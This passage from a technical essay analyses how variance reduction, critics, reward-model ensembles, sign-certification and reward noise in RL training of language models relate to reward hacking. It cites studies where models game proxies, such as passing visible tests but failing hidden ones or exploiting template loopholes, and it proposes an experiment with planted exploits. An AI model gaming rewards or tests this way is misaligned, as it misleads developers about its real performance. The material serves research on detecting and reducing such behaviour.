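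To isolate the effect of the GRPO advantage, they then sampled seven extra outputs per problem and used them only to calculate the advantage of the first. Test accuracy rose by a further 0 to 10 points. Using more outputs in the update, up to 64 per problem, added 4 to 17 points, and enlarging the batch from 32 to 128 problems added 0 to 5. The last two changes also gave the model more data per round, so some of the improvement may be faster learning. Accuracy alone can't show whether the methods changed how the models failed.

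Other results conflict on whether larger groups help. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) found that larger groups made training on the Countdown number puzzle steadier and more accurate. In classic control tasks, *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) found that groups of 8 generally beat groups of 16 to 128. Larger groups there meant fewer updates for the same amount of experience, and the paper suggests that the group average may have been a poor comparison because episodes visited different states.

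In standard GRPO, enlarging the group also changes the average update. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rarely solved problems, and that extra weight grows with the group size. On those problems, an exploit may have few honest solutions to compete with.

### Why a critic's errors don't average out

PPO can use its critic as a baseline, which estimates the average reward given the text written so far. Errors in this estimate can add variance but not bias, because the estimate is the same whichever token comes next. However, a critic that predicts 0 when most rewards are positive acts as a low baseline, which makes updates more committal.

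PPO can also replace part of the final reward with the critic's later predictions, which is called bootstrapping. This makes the update depend less on how the rest of the reply happens to turn out, but it adds the critic's errors to the expected update.

Suppose that A still leads to a reward of 1 and B to 0, but the critic predicts 0.5 after A and 0.6 after B. At even odds, the expected update is 0.25 times the difference between the two values. If the actual reward has weight w and the critic's prediction has weight 1 − w, the update is

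0.25 × [w − 0.1(1 − w)].

This is about 0.115 with w = 0.51 and 0.014 with w = 0.14. With w near zero, it is −0.025, so the policy learns to prefer B. A larger batch would only estimate that wrong direction more precisely.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* tests this trade-off in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Its three PPO settings differ in how much they rely on the critic. In long episodes, the actual reward keeps a weight of at least 51%, 14% or 0.0045%. The paper measures how closely a batch gradient points in the direction of the exact gradient, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The expected similarity is approximately

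c / √(1 + S/N),

where N is the batch size, S is the estimator's noise scale, and c is the similarity between its average and the exact gradient. As N grows, the similarity approaches c but can't exceed it.

Suppose a critic-based estimate has c = 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. At a batch size of 100, the similarity is 0.57 for the critic-based estimate and 0.30 for GRPO. At 10,000, it rises to 0.80 and 0.95, respectively. The two methods are equal at a batch size of 1,500.

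The experiments cover batch sizes from 4 to 65,536 in two simulated control tasks (Pendulum and HalfCheetah), from 4 to 4,096 in mathematics, and from 128 to 2,048 in computer terminal tasks. The table gives the batch size at and above which GRPO matches or outperforms PPO.

| Task | Heavy reliance on the critic | Moderate reliance | Light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | Leads from 4 | Leads from 4 | Leads from 4 |
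| Pendulum, 25 actions | Leads from 256 | Leads from 1,024 | Leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | Leads at 65,536 | Ties at 65,536 | Ties at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | Leads from 16 | Leads from 16 | Leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | Leads from 4,096 | Ties from 16,384 | Still behind |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Ties from 256 | Still behind | Still behind |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | Leads from 1,024 | Ties from 1,024 | Ties from 256 |
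| Terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-4B | Not tested | Ties at 2,048 | Ties at 2,048 |

In mathematics, the best PPO setting was 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points ahead at batch sizes of 4 and 16. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, but all methods were within 0.6 points at 2,048. The terminal results come from one training seed per setting.

Gradient measurements support the explanation. In HalfCheetah, every critic-based estimate had a lower c than GRPO's, and relying heavily on the critic lowered c further as training went on. The critic also had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the control tasks, using the critic only as a baseline gave almost the same scores as relying on it lightly, which suggests that light bootstrapping does little harm.

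The exact gradient in this study is the gradient of the training reward, so c = 1 means following the proxy faithfully. A critic's bias could therefore lead a policy away from an exploit as easily as towards one. But a critic also learns from proxy rewards. If "python" always earned a reward, a well-trained critic would predict a high reward as soon as that word appeared, and PPO could credit the word more precisely than GRPO, which gives every token in the reply the same advantage. The experiments rewarded correct answers and passing hidden tests and did not count exploits, so this possibility remains untested.

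### Averaging several reward models

Ensembles reduce a different kind of variance. Reward models trained on different samples of human choices, or from different random starting weights, make partly different errors. Averaging several models can remove the errors they don't share, whereas larger batches can't remove any of a reward model's errors.

If each model's error has a part shared by all the models, with variance S, and an individual part with variance I, the average of m models has error variance S + I/m. With S = I = 0.5, the variance falls from 1 for one model to 0.67 for three and 0.55 for ten, but never below 0.5. Under the KL-penalised objective described earlier, with Gaussian errors and a penalty of 0.2, the policy's average overestimate falls from 5 to 3.3 with three models and can't fall below 2.5.

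*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies ensembles of reward models, using a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. One of its methods, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, takes the average score and subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ono, Ackermann and colleagues cite this paper as showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking. They also cite a later study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that policies still exploit features that every model in the ensemble overrates.

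Penalising disagreement between reward models can favour an error they all share. Suppose three models score an honest reply 1, 2 and 3, and all score an exploit 1.9. The honest reply has the higher average, 2. Subtracting half the standard deviation lowers it to 1.59, but the exploit stays at 1.9 because the models agree on it.

### Checking whether the sign of the advantage is reliable

Ono and colleagues propose SignCert-PO, which needs only one reward model. If an error reverses the sign of an output's advantage, the policy learns the opposite of what it should. SignCert-PO estimates how easily each sign could be reversed.

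Most reward models convert a reply into a long list of numbers, its features, and then score it with a weighted sum of them. If h is the list for one reply and h̄ is the average over its group, the smallest change to the weights that can reverse the sign of its advantage A has size

Δ = |A| / |h − h̄|.

The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the largest error in the weights to guard against. A reply with unusual features and only a modest advantage has a small Δ, so it loses influence.

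For example, two replies in different groups both have an advantage of 2, but one is at distance 1 from its group's average features and the other at distance 4. Their values of Δ are 2 and 0.5. With ε = 1, the first advantage falls to 1 and the second becomes −2. The method therefore changes the expected update, and may reduce the probability of a reply that the reward model scored highly. Ono and colleagues set ε in each batch to reverse the advantages of a chosen share of outputs, between 10% and 50%.

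They compared the method with Dr. GRPO, the GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and with uncertainty-weighted optimisation using an ensemble of three smaller reward models. The table shows win rates against reference replies, as judged by the gold model. "Start" is the model after supervised fine-tuning.

| Task and policy | Start | Dr. GRPO | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
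| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did better than Dr. GRPO on AlpacaFarm but worse on every summarisation task. Replacing its three small reward models with three full-sized ones didn't help. The win rate for Pythia 1B with the full-sized models was 5.9%. Most of the ensemble results come from a single run.

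SignCert-PO made the largest difference for Pythia 1B. Dr. GRPO peaked at an average win rate of 55.8% and then fell to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. SignCert-PO therefore mainly prevented a late collapse, and stopping Dr. GRPO at its peak would have recovered most of the difference. SignCert-PO also had a higher win rate when judged by Gemma-3-27B, which is unrelated to the models in the experiment, at 43.7% compared with 13.3% for Dr. GRPO.

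SignCert-PO's advantage over Dr. GRPO was small or absent for the Qwen models on summarisation. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by gold-model win rate, which a developer without access to the true reward couldn't do. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, because both it and Dr. GRPO collapsed when that penalty was very weak.

Like gradient regularisation, SignCert-PO treats fragility as a warning sign, but it looks at fragility under changes to the reward model instead of the policy. An error with a large, stable margin would pass its test. The method also cannot be applied directly to a program that only accepts or rejects an answer, such as the checker that rewarded "python", because such a program has no weights to vary.

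### Adding noise to the reward

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding noise to rewards improved training, which suggests that noise is not generally harmful. The method adds a random number to each reward, drawn either uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05 or from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.03. With a Qwen2.5-7B model, the Gaussian version raised final accuracy from 89.07% to 90.76% on GSM8K and from 48.01% to 52.55% on MATH. It also reached roughly the accuracy of ordinary GRPO in about a tenth of the updates.

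Razin and colleagues prove that learning is slow when the reward spread is low. Wei and colleagues base their explanation on this theorem, adding the variance of the noise to the spread, and conclude that noise shortens the minimum training time. But the spread speeds up learning because it reflects real differences between outputs. The theorem describes training on the exact gradient, and Wei and colleagues themselves prove that zero-mean noise leaves this gradient unchanged.

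The effect of the noise is also too small to explain a tenfold speed-up. The added noise has a variance of about 0.0008. If half of all answers passed, the variance of the pass/fail outcomes would be 0.25, and adding the noise would shorten the minimum time by about 0.1%. Even with a pass rate of 1%, the reduction would be under 3%.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a better explanation. Dithering breaks ties between rewards within a group, and the division scales the tiny random differences up to full-sized advantages. If every GSM8K problem had a pass rate of 89%, about 39% of groups of eight would contain only correct answers, and with dithering each of these would produce a large random update. The added noise hardly matters in groups with both right and wrong answers. The random updates average to zero, but clipping could bias them, and they might also move a policy out of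 a region where it has stopped learning.

Wei and colleagues found that dithering made no visible difference with continuous reward-model scores, which rarely tie. But it did improve Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, from 86.13% to 87.69%. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division can't be the whole explanation. Performance fell when the noise was ten times as large.

The experiments measured accuracy, not exploits. If a policy already used a fully rewarded exploit in every reply, dithering would make the policy start changing again under standard GRPO, but would not move it towards honest solutions on average. An ensemble, a sign check or an audit can do so if it lowers the exploit's effective reward.

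### Tests against a known true reward

A few experiments come close to testing whether variance reduction affects reward hacking. Ono and colleagues varied the group size while keeping the batch size, measured in total outputs, fixed. Dr. GRPO's win rate for Pythia 1B was 26.2% with groups of 4, 21.0% with groups of 8 and 23.2% with groups of 16. The standard deviation between seeds was 5.4 points for groups of 8, so there is no clear trend. All three win rates were far below the 55.8% that the policy reached during training with groups of 8, so larger groups don't seem to have prevented the collapse. However, larger groups also meant fewer prompts per batch, so the test changed the quality of the baseline more than the overall noise.

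In the translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, the model exploited the readability score more when groups were larger. When they rescaled the two rewards separately, the same change in group size moved each score by only 0.01, so larger groups seem to have amplified an imbalance already in the reward. Removing the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, made little difference to the English–Chinese exploit. Under Dr. GRPO, 70.7% of outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 68.7% under GRPO.

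The choice of algorithm mattered more in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained models on a reward that a fixed template could exploit and judged the results with an independent oracle. It compared GRPO, its variant DAPO, and RLOO (REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline). RLOO did the most damage, making replies to harmless requests worse in 79.5% of cases for a 2-billion-parameter model and 86.1% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

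The paper attributes GRPO's robustness to its normalisation. Dividing by the standard deviation limits any advantage in a group of eight to 2.65, however large the reward, whereas RLOO's leave-one-out advantage grows in proportion to the reward. But DAPO also normalises within groups, and at the smaller size it did about as badly as RLOO. How quickly each method raises the proxy reward may matter more. At that size, RLOO raised it fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO, so GRPO may have been at an earlier stage of the same process. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to exploit the same loophole with both RLOO and GRPO.

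When an exploit earns high reward, noise seems to make little difference to the outcome. Moya and colleagues used only 16 outputs per round in their digit task, so their updates were very noisy, yet acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five seeds, as in their theory of exact gradients. In *hacktrace* (2026), seven runs with different seeds and no penalty for hacking passed the visible tests on 90–100% of programming problems but passed all the tests on only 1.7%. A penalty based on a hacking detector changes the reward instead of the noise, and with Qwen3-14B it raised honest passes from 3.8% to 37.6% of attempts.

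### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary batch size, train each policy to the same proxy reward, and then count exploits against a known true reward. Such an experiment could use the existing setup of Khalifa and colleagues, who record the true reward alongside the proxy and can plant an exploit by including examples of cheating in the data a model trains on before reinforcement learning.

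Lyu and colleagues measure when an exploit takes hold. Every ten updates, their policy answers 100 problems twice, and they calculate the share of answers that use a given trick, are wrong and still pass. They consider the exploit to have taken hold when this share is at least five percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive tests.

A batch-size experiment also has to separate the effect of noise from the effects of learning speed and the number of updates. Li and colleagues treat the learning rate as part of the batch-size setting. The table applies the simple theory of Adam to four settings, starting from the 300 updates of 256 outputs that Lyu and colleagues used. Every setting moves the policy the same distance along the average gradient. The original learning rate is η.

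| Outputs per update | Added reward noise | Learning rate | Updates | Relative variance of random movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | No | η | 300 | 1 |
| 1,024 | No | 2η | 75 | 1 |
| 1,024 | No | η | 150 | 0.5 |
| 256 | Yes | 2η | 300 | 4 |

Comparing the first two settings tests whether batch size matters when accumulated noise stays the same. The third halves the noise but uses twice as many outputs. The fourth gives the cleanest comparison with the first because both use the same number of outputs and updates. When noise dominates the gradient, adding reward noise with three times the variance of the original reward roughly quadruples the gradient variance. The algorithm should not divide by the group's standard deviation, since that would also change the expected update.

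The planted exploit should appear in about 5% of outputs at the start of training. A batch of 256 would then contain about 13 examples of it, so the larger batches would have little advantage in discovering it. The exploit's reward should also be close to that of an honest solution, because a much higher reward would make almost every run end in hacking.

Testing exploits that earn slightly less, the same, or slightly more proxy reward than honest solutions would distinguish the main explanations. If noise only weakens the effect of differences in proxy reward, the noisiest setting should produce more exploits than the other settings when exploits earn less, and fewer when they earn more. When the rewards are equal, noise should mainly increase the variation between runs. If the noisiest setting produces more exploits in all three cases, that would suggest that noise steers optimisation toward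 exploits whatever their relative reward.

Such an experiment would need many seeds. Ten runs per setting would usually be enough to detect a change from 20% to 80% in the share of runs that end in hacking. Detecting a change from 30% to 50% would take about 93 runs per setting, so it would be practical to start with small models.
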